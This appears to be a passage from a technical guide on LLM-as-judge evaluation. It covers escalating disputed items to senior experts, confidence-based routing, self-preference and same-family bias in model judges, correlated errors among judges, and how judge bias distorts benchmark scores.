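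Negi and colleagues also used the model that annotated best in the first round as the adjudicator. They acknowledge that this could bias the model toward its own earlier answers, a form of self-preference. One of their examples shows this risk. A customer wrote, "It arrived so fast and customer service was great." The rules allowed only subjects named in the text, but the model listed "delivery", a word the customer hadn't used. As adjudicator, the same model kept "delivery", while a voting rule that required two annotators to agree on overlapping words removed it.

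The formula shows why reusing a grader to break a tie is a problem. Suppose two equally good experts split and the evaluator asks one of them to decide. If that expert always repeats the earlier grade, *q* is 0.5, because each expert is right on half of their splits. Final accuracy is then 80%, which is what one expert would achieve alone. The same is true when a person and a model disagree and the evaluator runs the model again.

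Two runs of the same model can disagree, but their errors are far from independent, so a majority vote over repeated runs corrects few of them. Grayzel ran one of the cheap judges, GPT-OSS-120B, three more times on a set of 200 proofs. The runs matched the human grades 84.2% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 84.7%. A majority vote of three equally accurate judges with independent errors would have matched about 93%.

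A reused judge can improve if it receives new information. In *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms* (Susnjak, Brehme and colleagues, 2026), three models classified 8,630 abstracts, mostly by which side of the controversy they supported. For 144 abstracts, all three labels differed. One of the three models, Grok-4 Fast, then chose the final labels after rereading each abstract with all three labels and the reasons for them. The other models' reasons might have changed its label, but the researchers state that this step added no independent adjudicator.

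Earlier votes can also decide a dispute without running a model again, as they did in the five-way vote in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* The two people's votes canceled out, so the two models had the majority whenever they agreed, even though the models' reasons had already failed to settle the dispute.

Another option is to leave the item undecided. The models in the Lyme project also classified each study's design. On 37 papers all three gave different answers, and Susnjak and colleagues recorded those designs as unresolved.

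## Which items should go to senior experts?

An evaluator who leaves an item undecided can still send it to a senior expert. Senior experts rarely have time for more than a small share of the work, so someone has to choose which items they review. A review is most useful when it corrects a wrong grade. The most disputed items aren't always the best ones to send, because experts would keep disagreeing about some of them no matter how many people reviewed them.

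### Four signals that an item needs review

An evaluator can look for disagreement between experts, disagreement between an expert and a model judge, low confidence from a single judge, or disagreement among several judges.

| Signal | What it requires | What it tends to catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts differ | Two expert grades | One expert's slip, an unclear rubric, a difference of opinion | Errors that both experts make |
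| An expert and a model judge differ | One expert grade and one model grade | Expert slips that the model doesn't repeat | Errors that the expert and the model share |
| A judge has low confidence | One or more runs of a model | Items that the model finds hard | Errors that the model makes confidently |
| Several model judges differ | Runs of several models | Borderline items, and items that only some models can solve | Errors that the models share |

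An evaluator can check for low model confidence and disagreement among models before any expert has read the item, but these signals mainly predict the models' own errors. If an expert's grade stands unless a senior expert changes it, the evaluator needs to find the expert's errors, and a conflict between the expert and the model is more direct evidence of those. The clinical exam used this signal, which picked out 10.5% of the checklist items.

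### How "Trust or Escalate" works

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents the best-known method based on confidence. Its judges compare two AI-written texts and choose the better one. The method has five steps.

1. The evaluator collects items that people have already labeled, typically about 500. If several people labeled an item, the majority label counts.
2. The judge grades each of these items, and the evaluator estimates its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.
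3. The evaluator sets a high threshold and looks only at the items where the judge's confidence reaches it. The evaluator counts how often the judge disagrees with the human label on these items, then calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the size of the sample.
4. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step for as long as the upper bound stays within a chosen limit, and keeps the last threshold that passes.
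5. On new items, the evaluator accepts the judge's verdict if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the item goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the item gets no grade.

Senior experts could take the items left without a grade, though Jung and colleagues didn't test that.

The upper bound in step 3 is a safety margin. Suppose the evaluator wants at most 10% disagreement and accepts a 10% risk that the sample is misleading. If 200 labeled items reach the threshold, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them (7%). With 15, the true rate could too easily be above 10%. With fewer than 22 items, even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough to meet this standard.

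The margin makes a large difference. On a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method graded 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Jung and colleagues also tested GPT-4-turbo alone with no margin, using the lowest threshold that met the target on the labeled sample. That approach met the target on new items only 47.5% of the time.

The method also needs a good estimate of confidence. The confidence that models state tends to overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with a few examples of one real annotator's past choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut the typical gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its actual agreement with people from about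 22 percentage points to about 10.

### What the guarantee covers

Let *f*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on item *x*, *c*(*x*) its confidence, λ the threshold, and *y* the human label. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method ensures that

P(*f*(*x*) = *y* | *c*(*x*) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

When the judge is confident enough to grade a new item, its grade will match the human label at least 1 − α of the time. An unrepresentative calibration sample could make this false, but the chance of that is at most δ. In the example with 200 items, α and δ are both 10%.

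The guarantee concerns agreement with people, who can be wrong. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a user asks who Nikola Tesla was. One answer is "A great electrical engineer". The other is a paragraph that calls Tesla "she" and credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. Every annotator preferred the paragraph, and a small model judge confidently agreed. The paragraph may be more helpful, but the method would count their agreement as a success even if the evaluator wanted to know which answer was accurate.

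Suppose the human labels are wrong on 20% of the pass-or-fail items that a judge accepts, and the judge matches the labels on 90%. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It would be 90% if every mismatch were a human error that the judge avoided, and 70% if the judge repeated every human error and added its own.

The guarantee also assumes that new items come from the same source as the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by calibrating the method on some models' answers and using it to grade other models' answers. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although it graded fewer items. This is encouraging for an evaluator who wants to grade a newly released model on familiar questions, but it doesn't show that a threshold set on general chat would work for medical advice.

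### How well confidence finds errors

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, using JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and no text. They accepted JEV's verdict when the highest probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. They fixed this threshold before testing it on 1,610 pairs of answers.

JEV handed off 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of its errors. By these figures, people reviewing those pairs would have found JEV errors in about 25% of them, compared with about 9% of pairs picked at random and 2% of the pairs JEV kept. The combined system was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

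The same threshold escalated 25% of pairs from RewardBench, which mostly contains ordinary preferences, but 65% from JudgeBench, which has harder questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. An evaluator with a fixed number of senior reviews would therefore need to rank items by confidence instead of using a threshold.

A threshold that works on average can also fail on the hardest items. Li and colleagues used 96 labeled pairs to choose a threshold for a version that passed items to GPT-5.6 Sol, aiming to stay within two points of that model's accuracy. On new RewardBench pairs, the combined system beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.8 points, but on JudgeBench it trailed it by 4.8 points. Only 32 of the 96 pairs came from JudgeBench. An evaluator with both routine and difficult items should therefore check the threshold on each group separately.

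Confidence is least useful when something misleads the judge. Li and colleagues tested pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. When JEV's confidence was between 0.9 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs (17%), compared with 7 of 136 (5%) when both answers had the same style. On another set, JEV had to find false statements in general prose without a reference text. It was right only 53.5% of the time despite an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence was unrelated to its errors.

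Two confident judges can also be wrong about the same item. JEV gave a probability of 1 to its verdict on 2,332 items but contradicted the recorded label on about 50 of them. On all but two of the 2,332, GPT-6 Astra was right when JEV was right and wrong when JEV was wrong, so using it as a second judge would have changed almost nothing.

Some of these apparent errors may be errors in the labels. A human reviewer checked 26 answers from HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy, where both judges had contradicted the recorded label. The evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them. If two capable judges agree with each other and contradict an expert's grade, a senior expert should probably review that grade early, even though neither judge is uncertain.

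Another way to estimate a judge's confidence is to run it repeatedly. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model, to grade short science answers ten times each. They accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed, and raised the required share from 55% to 95%.

| Grading scale | Share of answers graded | Accuracy on those answers |
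|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 98.2%, falling to 85.6% | 77.4%, rising to 81.1% |
| Five labels | 92.8%, falling to 54% | 59.3%, rising to 64.1% |

On the two-label scale, these figures imply that the model was wrong on almost half of the additional answers it held back, about twice its usual error rate. On the five-label scale, it was wrong on 47% of the answers it held back and 41% overall, so its choice of which answers to hold back was only slightly better than random. After holding back nearly half the answers, it was still wrong on more than a third of the rest.

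A model can give the same grade on every run and still be wrong, because it can misread the rubric the same way each time. Deng and colleagues found that their model was more lenient than the human graders and often called irrelevant answers partially correct. If it made this mistake in all ten runs, the item would never reach a person. The study also didn't have people grade the answers the model held back, so it doesn't show how accurate the final grades would have been.

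### What disagreement among judges adds

Using different models can expose errors that one model would repeat, but only if the models judge differently. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) call a judge a "copy" if its verdict adds no information to the other judges' verdicts. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the best single judge predicted human preferences 62.6% of the time, and all seven judges together 61.9%. Copies seldom disagree, and their agreement is weak evidence that a grade is right.

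Asking one model to play several experts doesn't seem to help much. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models profiles of two education experts and asked them to label what tutors said to students. The same model playing different experts agreed with itself at a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90, while different models playing the same expert agreed at about 0.48 to 0.64, so the main study used models from six companies.

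Even when the judges are different models, their disagreement can be a poor way to find bad work. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three strong models score 3,000 AI translations of Buddhist texts from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Reviewing the 300 translations with the lowest average scores would have caught 81.6% of the major errors, compared with 45.9% for the 300 on which the scores differed most and about 10% for a random 300.

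The same three models had also supplied the error labels, this time with a human translation to help them, which probably made their average scores seem better at predicting errors than they were. Metzger therefore labeled 500 translations by hand, deliberately including many difficult cases, and found 91 major errors. The 50 translations with the lowest average scores contained 43 of them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rated 0.924 at separating major errors from the rest, and the spread of scores rated 0.755.

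Low scores worked better because judges often agree that a translation is bad. But Metzger was looking for bad translations that would otherwise go out unreviewed. If the evaluator already rejects low-scoring work, a senior expert who reads only that work will find good work the judges wrongly rejected but will miss the bad work they passed.

### When another expert's opinion would help

Selecting items by the model's low confidence may also pick out items on which people would never agree. Jung and colleagues asked three to five people to judge each item in a sample. On average, 81.5% sided with the majority on items the method had left ungraded, compared with 90.2% on items it had graded. They saw this as a sign that the method picks out subjective items. The senior expert may therefore receive many questions with no settled answer.

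Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates two reasons why an evaluator might be unsure what the next expert will say. Experts may really be divided, in which case another label won't make them less so. Or the evaluator may not yet know what experts think, in which case another label helps. Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Let *p* be the true shares of experts who would give each grade, *m* the evaluator's current estimate of those shares, and *y* the next expert's grade. Then

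H(*m*) = E[H(*p*)] + I(*y*; *p*).

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the grades are spread. The left side is the total uncertainty about the next grade. The first term on the right is the disagreement that would remain even if the evaluator surveyed every expert. The last term is how much the evaluator would learn about the experts' views from the next grade, and only this term shrinks as the evaluator collects more labels.

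To estimate these terms, Lail has a model judge predict the shares of experts who would give each grade. A regression on existing labels then estimates how many expert labels that prediction is worth, and the evaluator adds the actual labels for the item. If the prediction is worth λ labels (a different λ from Jung and colleagues' threshold) and *n* experts have already graded the item, the expected benefit of one more label is

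(1 − Σ*m*ⱼ²) / (λ + *n* + 1)²,

where *m*ⱼ is the estimated share of experts who would give grade *j*, and the benefit is the expected fall in squared error. The three items below are invented, and the model's prediction counts as five labels, about what Lail found on real data.

| Item | Estimated split among experts | Expert labels so far | Total uncertainty, in bits | Benefit of one more label |
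|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50–50 | 10, split evenly | 1.00 | 0.0020 |
| B | 50–50 | None | 1.00 | 0.0139 |
| C | 90–10 | None | 0.47 | 0.0050 |

Another label is worth about seven times as much on B as on A, although the two look equally uncertain. A label on C is worth more than twice as much as one on A, even though the model predicts near consensus on C. An evaluator who always sends the most contested items to senior experts would choose A over C and learn less.

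Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how the people would divide, and Lail revealed between 0 and 10 of the labels for each pair. Lail then used different rules to choose a tenth of the pairs to receive more labels. The error is the total gap between the estimated and actual shares of people giving each answer.

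| How the rule chose pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most doubt that labels could reduce | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty in the model's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

In an exploratory comparison, the new rule removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. The version Lail had planned to test, which used the formula for the benefit of a label, removed 12.7 units of error, and its advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive. Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as the new rule and needs no model. The annotators were crowd workers, so the result may not carry over to experts.

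The model's stated confidence was also unreliable in a separate experiment. Lail gave GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 imaginary weighted dice and asked it to predict their rolls. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no useful information, but only 15 when the description gave nearly everything it needed and its predictions were almost perfect.

Lail's method estimates what a group of experts would say, so it treats a new label as one more opinion from the same group. A senior expert may contribute more, such as by pointing out a faulty citation that half the referees missed. Experts can also reduce their disagreement without a senior expert. In He and colleagues' tutoring project, the two experts initially disagreed on 336 of 825 items (41%), then agreed on final labels through discussion. Sending an evenly split item to a senior expert is most wasteful when the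 experts have already compared reasons and still disagree.

### Using disputed items to fix the instructions

A senior expert's time is better used when a ruling on one item also settles others. A study by He and colleagues used disputed items this way. Six models labeled 6,595 remarks by tutors, using an early codebook with written definitions of 30 labels. Two experts then each labeled 60 remarks on which the models disagreed and explained their choices, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol used the explanations to rewrite the codebook.

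He and his colleagues tested each codebook by having the six models label another 4,032 remarks, on which the experts had already agreed. The models' combined labels matched the experts' 53.4% of the time with the early codebook and 64.9% with the rewritten one. A version that the experts had spent six months revising themselves reached 57.8%. Labeling and explaining the 120 disputed remarks took each expert about 2.8 hours.

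Accuracy depended heavily on how the experts contributed. It was at best 53.7% when they reviewed edits that the model had drafted without their guidance. It reached 60.5% when they answered general questions about the labels, which took each expert about three hours. Experts seem to have shared more useful knowledge when they saw a difficult case and explained a decision than when they checked a model's proposed rule.

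The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed items, because no version of it used randomly chosen ones. He and colleagues also selected for variety. For each of 12 labels, they picked remarks to cover as many competing labels as possible, and used the amount of disagreement only to break ties. Three hours of work also didn't replace six months of it, because by then each expert had spent an estimated 300 hours on the project, and the test measured agreement with labels that the same two experts had produced.

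### How to spend 100 senior reviews

All the rates in this example are invented. An expert and a model judge each grade 1,000 items pass or fail, and the expert's grade stands unless a senior expert changes it. Senior experts have time to review 100 items. A senior expert could recognize the right grade on 900 of the 1,000 items. The other 100 are matters of opinion on which experts would split evenly, so neither grade is wrong.

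| Type of item | Items | Expert wrong | Expert and judge differ | Expert wrong where they differ | In the judge's 100 least confident | Expert wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Hard, with a right answer | 200 | 50 | 54 | 34 | 45 | 15 |
| Matter of opinion | 100 | – | 50 | – | 50 | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 120 | 40 | 100 | 15 |

The expert and the judge differ on 120 items, so the evaluator picks 100 of those at random. The results are as follows.

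| How the evaluator chooses 100 items | Wrong grades found | Reviews spent on matters of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 10 |
| Lowest confidence | 15 | 50 |
| Expert and judge differ | 33 | 42 |
| Expert and judge differ, leaving out matters of opinion | 41 | 0 |

Reviewing 100 disagreements finds more than five times as many wrong grades as reviewing 100 random items, even though 42 of those disagreements are matters of opinion. If the evaluator could recognize matters of opinion and settle them with a general ruling, 70 reviews would cover all the other disagreements and find 40 wrong grades. Using the remaining 30 reviews on random undisputed items would find about one more.

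These results depend on the judge applying the rubric correctly. If it were too strict and disputed another 200 correct grades, there would be 320 disagreements. A random 100 of them would contain only 12 or 13 wrong grades, fewer than a review of low-confidence items would find. An evaluator should therefore review a small batch of disagreements first, and fix the judge's instructions if most of them are false alarms.

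In this example, the expert and the judge also make the same mistake on 20 items, which only random audits of undisputed items could reveal.

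## Does the judge make the same mistakes as the model it grades?

The judge and the model it grades are both language models that usually learn from much of the same text and sometimes come from the same company. If they make the same mistake, the judge can't catch it. When two experts split because one of them missed an error, a judge that also misses it will side with the wrong expert.

One proof from First Proof used an "almost everywhere" result as if it held everywhere. A model judge might pass this proof out of self-preference, because the judge itself or a closely related model wrote it. It might also pass any fluent, confident proof, whoever wrote it. Or the judge might make the same mistake about the cited theorem as the model that wrote the proof, and so pass the argument whatever its style or author.

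Researchers can test why a judge misses a model's mistakes by changing one thing at a time. To test for self-preference, they replace the answer with an equally bad one from a different model. To test for a preference for a writing style, they change the style and keep the content. To test for a shared false belief, they give the judge a correct reference answer and see whether it now finds the error. The cause matters because switching to a judge from another company may remove self-preference but leave the same false beliefs.

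### Favoring its own answers, or better ones?

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of the same answer, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

That difference can also come from poor grading, since a model that got a question wrong may struggle to grade anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They recorded how likely the judge was to choose its own answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with one from another model that had also lost to the rival, and counted only how much more likely the judge was to choose its own.

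On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 65% and other models' worse answers about 42%, a self-preference of 23 percentage points. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the two figures were almost the same, at about 35%. Across 37,448 comparisons, poor grading accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference tended to be greater in larger models, so it may not disappear as models improve.

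*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect between models in the same family. Judges from each of four open-model families graded answers from all four families, but no judge graded its own output. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Whose answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Same-family advantage |
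|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points, before rounding |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased toward their own families' answers. This is clear from comparing different judges on the same family's answers, which removes differences in answer quality. Each judge's raw figures suggest a large bias for Qwen and none for Yi, because all the judges together rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of their comparisons and other families' answers 46%, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%.

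The average advantage was 6.7 points. Awuni and colleagues also checked it against 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed on the better answer, and accounting for the human verdict didn't reduce the effect. However, the judges were weak. Together they matched the human consensus only 57% of the time, and 55% of their verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places.

The same-family effect was close to zero in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical proofs with better judges. Experts and seven model judges graded the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was between −0.014 and +0.033 after adjustment for the experts' grades and each judge's general strictness. A detailed rubric for each problem may have left less room for favoritism, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

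### OpenAI's grader on OpenAI's models

In OpenAI's GDPval, self-preference could affect a published ranking, because the automated grader is based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 is one of the models it grades. The grader's overall agreement with experts was about five points below the experts' agreement with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues found that this gap was smallest for models from other companies and larger for capable OpenAI models, which they connect to earlier findings that models favor their own responses.

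Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so would other things. Experts also agree less with one another about work from capable models, because it is harder to tell from a professional's. A fair comparison therefore has to set the grader's agreement on each model against the experts' agreement on that same model. The agreement measure also hides the direction of the errors. It codes a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then calculates

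agreement = average of 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|.

If an expert calls a comparison a tie, the grader loses the same half point for calling it a win as for calling it a loss, so agreement would drop equally whether the grader was too hard on GPT-5 or too generous. To test for favoritism, OpenAI would need to average the grader's score minus the expert's score separately for each model. A positive average for OpenAI's models and one near zero for the others would be strong evidence of favoritism.

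### Names and familiar writing

A judge can favor its own work only if something in the prompt sets that work apart, most obviously a label. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of written text, which removed differences in style. When the prompt didn't show who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labels attributing a selection to the judge itself raised its score, and labels attributing it to another model lowered it, whether or not the labels were true.

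Evaluators should remove model names, although that may not be enough to hide which model wrote a long document. GDPval removed model names from filenames, but Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok in the work. Style may also have identified the models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person.

Much of the same-family advantage probably arises because judges prefer writing that is more predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each successive word or part of a word. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to text from their own family. When the researchers adjusted for predictability, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. The analysis can't prove that familiarity caused the preference, but it fits Chae and colleagues' finding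 that blind judges had no self-preference when there was no writing to recognize.

If so, self-preference overlaps with a preference for certain styles of writing, and a judge from another family can still be a poor choice if it prefers a style close to the graded model's. Style can also mislead a judge when it grades unrelated models. JEV, the commercial judge in Li and colleagues' tests, made more confident errors when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. In the proof study, the grades from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro's did not. The correlations were only about 0.16, and better proofs might also tend to have denser notation.

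### When the judge doesn't know the answer either

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about shared false beliefs. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the answers. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered incorrectly.

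In one test, the judge had to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| What GPT-4o received | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's reference answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

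Without help, GPT-4o judged answers well when it could answer the question itself and poorly when it couldn't. Giving it an expert's reference answer removed most of this gap, so the main problem was missing knowledge rather than an inability to compare answers. Writing its own answer first made GPT-4o a worse judge on the questions it had got wrong, because it then compared other answers with its mistake.

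The harm from shared mistakes depends on how often the judge and the graded model give the same wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. The judge would also get 20 of those 30 wrong, and on 12 of them it would give the same wrong answer as the model. If the judge passes every answer that matches its own, the model's score rises from 70 to 82, even if the judge grades all the other answers correctly.

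Sharing 12 wrong answers out of 20 is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks, when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An evaluator who judged independence by company name would have treated these two models as independent.

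More accurate models also had more correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases, and that judges favor models that behave like themselves. A stronger judge is still usually better because it makes fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes it does make are more likely to be ones the graded model also makes.

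### The 84 confident errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. It compares JEV, which returns only probabilities, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reason before they answer. The judges graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts on scales with several levels. The paper then takes JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all.

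On JEV's 84 errors, the other three judges gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). Some matches would happen by chance, particularly if all the judges are strict. To estimate how many, the researchers checked how often each judge gave that same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human label. At those rates, about 50% of the verdicts would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated JEV's wrong grade 95% of the time.

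One explanation is that many of these weren't clear errors. Of the 84 items, 72 came from datasets with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. If people were divided and all four models chose the less popular grade, the models may share a defensible reading. But people often differ by a level on this kind of scale, so a high share of split items isn't surprising. Disagreement can't explain the other 10 items, on which the raters were unanimous.

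Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. On a set of essays by English learners, 36% of the human grades were in the top two levels, compared with fewer than 5% of the grades from JEV and from each of the three language models. Unwritten conventions don't explain everything, because a second probability-only judge, Perplexity's Decider, graded the essays about as accurately as the human raters did. Still, the three language models repeated 87% of the Decider's confident errors, which fits the wider pattern.

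Either way, the result counts against using models to break ties. Evaluators use a tiebreaker on the items that people disagree about, and JEV's confident errors were concentrated on those items. Adding three more judges would have produced nearly the same verdicts and made a disputed grade look like a consensus.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

If *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation *r*, the panel is worth about

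*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With *r* at 0, nine judges are worth nine votes. With *r* at 1, they are worth one. With *r* at 0.44, they are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses this formula, which comes from survey statistics. Kohli scored each judge 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right, then averaged the correlations between all 36 pairs of judges. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, the average was 0.44 and the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. On 1,000 items from a test of whether one sentence implies another, the average was 0.39 and the judges were worth 2.18 votes.

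"Two votes" means that the average of the nine verdicts is about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. This doesn't measure the panel's accuracy, so Kohli also simulated nine judges who had the same individual error rates but voted independently. Their majority was right on 94% of the sentence items, compared with 72% for the real panel, which did about as well as its best member. On RewardBench, the real panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%.

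Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence items and were wrong on about 29 of them. Judges whose errors were independent would almost never have all been wrong on the same item.

Some of these errors are open to dispute, as with JEV. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 crowd workers, and deliberately included many items that divided them. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the workers agreed, and RewardBench has fixed answers. People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten of the crowd workers would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though the comparison favors them because the same group defined the correct answers.

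Models' errors can be even more correlated when they make predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models count as 1.2 independent votes, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

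### What a biased judge does to a benchmark score

Suppose experts agree on 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and split on the other 300. The graded model deserves to win half of the split items, but the judge favors it on 60%. It then wins 180 instead of 150, and its score rises by three points. If *s* is the share of items that are split, *b* the share of those that the judge awards to the model, and *t* the share it deserves, the score changes by

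*s*(*b* − *t*).

A larger benchmark wouldn't reduce this error. It would only give a narrower confidence interval around the wrong score.

A three-point shift can easily change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.1 points between neighbors among the top ten models on one version of AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard. They also measured a 6.7-point advantage for models from the judge's own family. If a related model judged every item, that advantage would exceed eight of the nine gaps. If it judged only the 30% of items on which graders disagreed, and had the same bias on them, the advantage would be 2 points.

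A judge can also distort scores by being too lenient with every model it grades, as the proof study by Gonzalez and colleagues shows. Five models attempted 272 problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
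| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the others. DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly canceled each other out. For every 1,000 proofs, it passed about 128 flawed ones and failed about 83 sound ones. An evaluator who compared only the pass rates would have missed most of those errors.

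Leniency makes models look more alike, because weaker models produce more flawed proofs and so get more undeserved passes. If a judge passes a share *L* of flawed proofs and fails a share *H* of sound ones, the measured gap between two models is the true gap times 1 − *L* − *H*. With GPT-5.2 Pro as the judge, that factor is about 0.53, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 5. The order of the models would stay the same if the judge made these errors equally often on every model's proofs.

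The judges' bias varied by field. Scores were most inflated in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's averaged 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts by about 0.15, apparently because they penalized the omission of standard steps that a specialist would also leave out. A model weak in combinatorics and strong in complex analysis could therefore be scored too high in the first field and too low in the second.

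In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) used two judges, GPT-5 mini and the older, specialized Omni-Judge, to check five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-style problems. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher.

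Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the disagreements about GPT-5's answers. In the cases without faulty problems or answer keys, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it treated equal mathematical expressions as different. GPT-5 mini comes from the same company as GPT-5, but replacing it with Omni-Judge to avoid self-preference would have made the scores much less accurate.

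### Choosing a different judge

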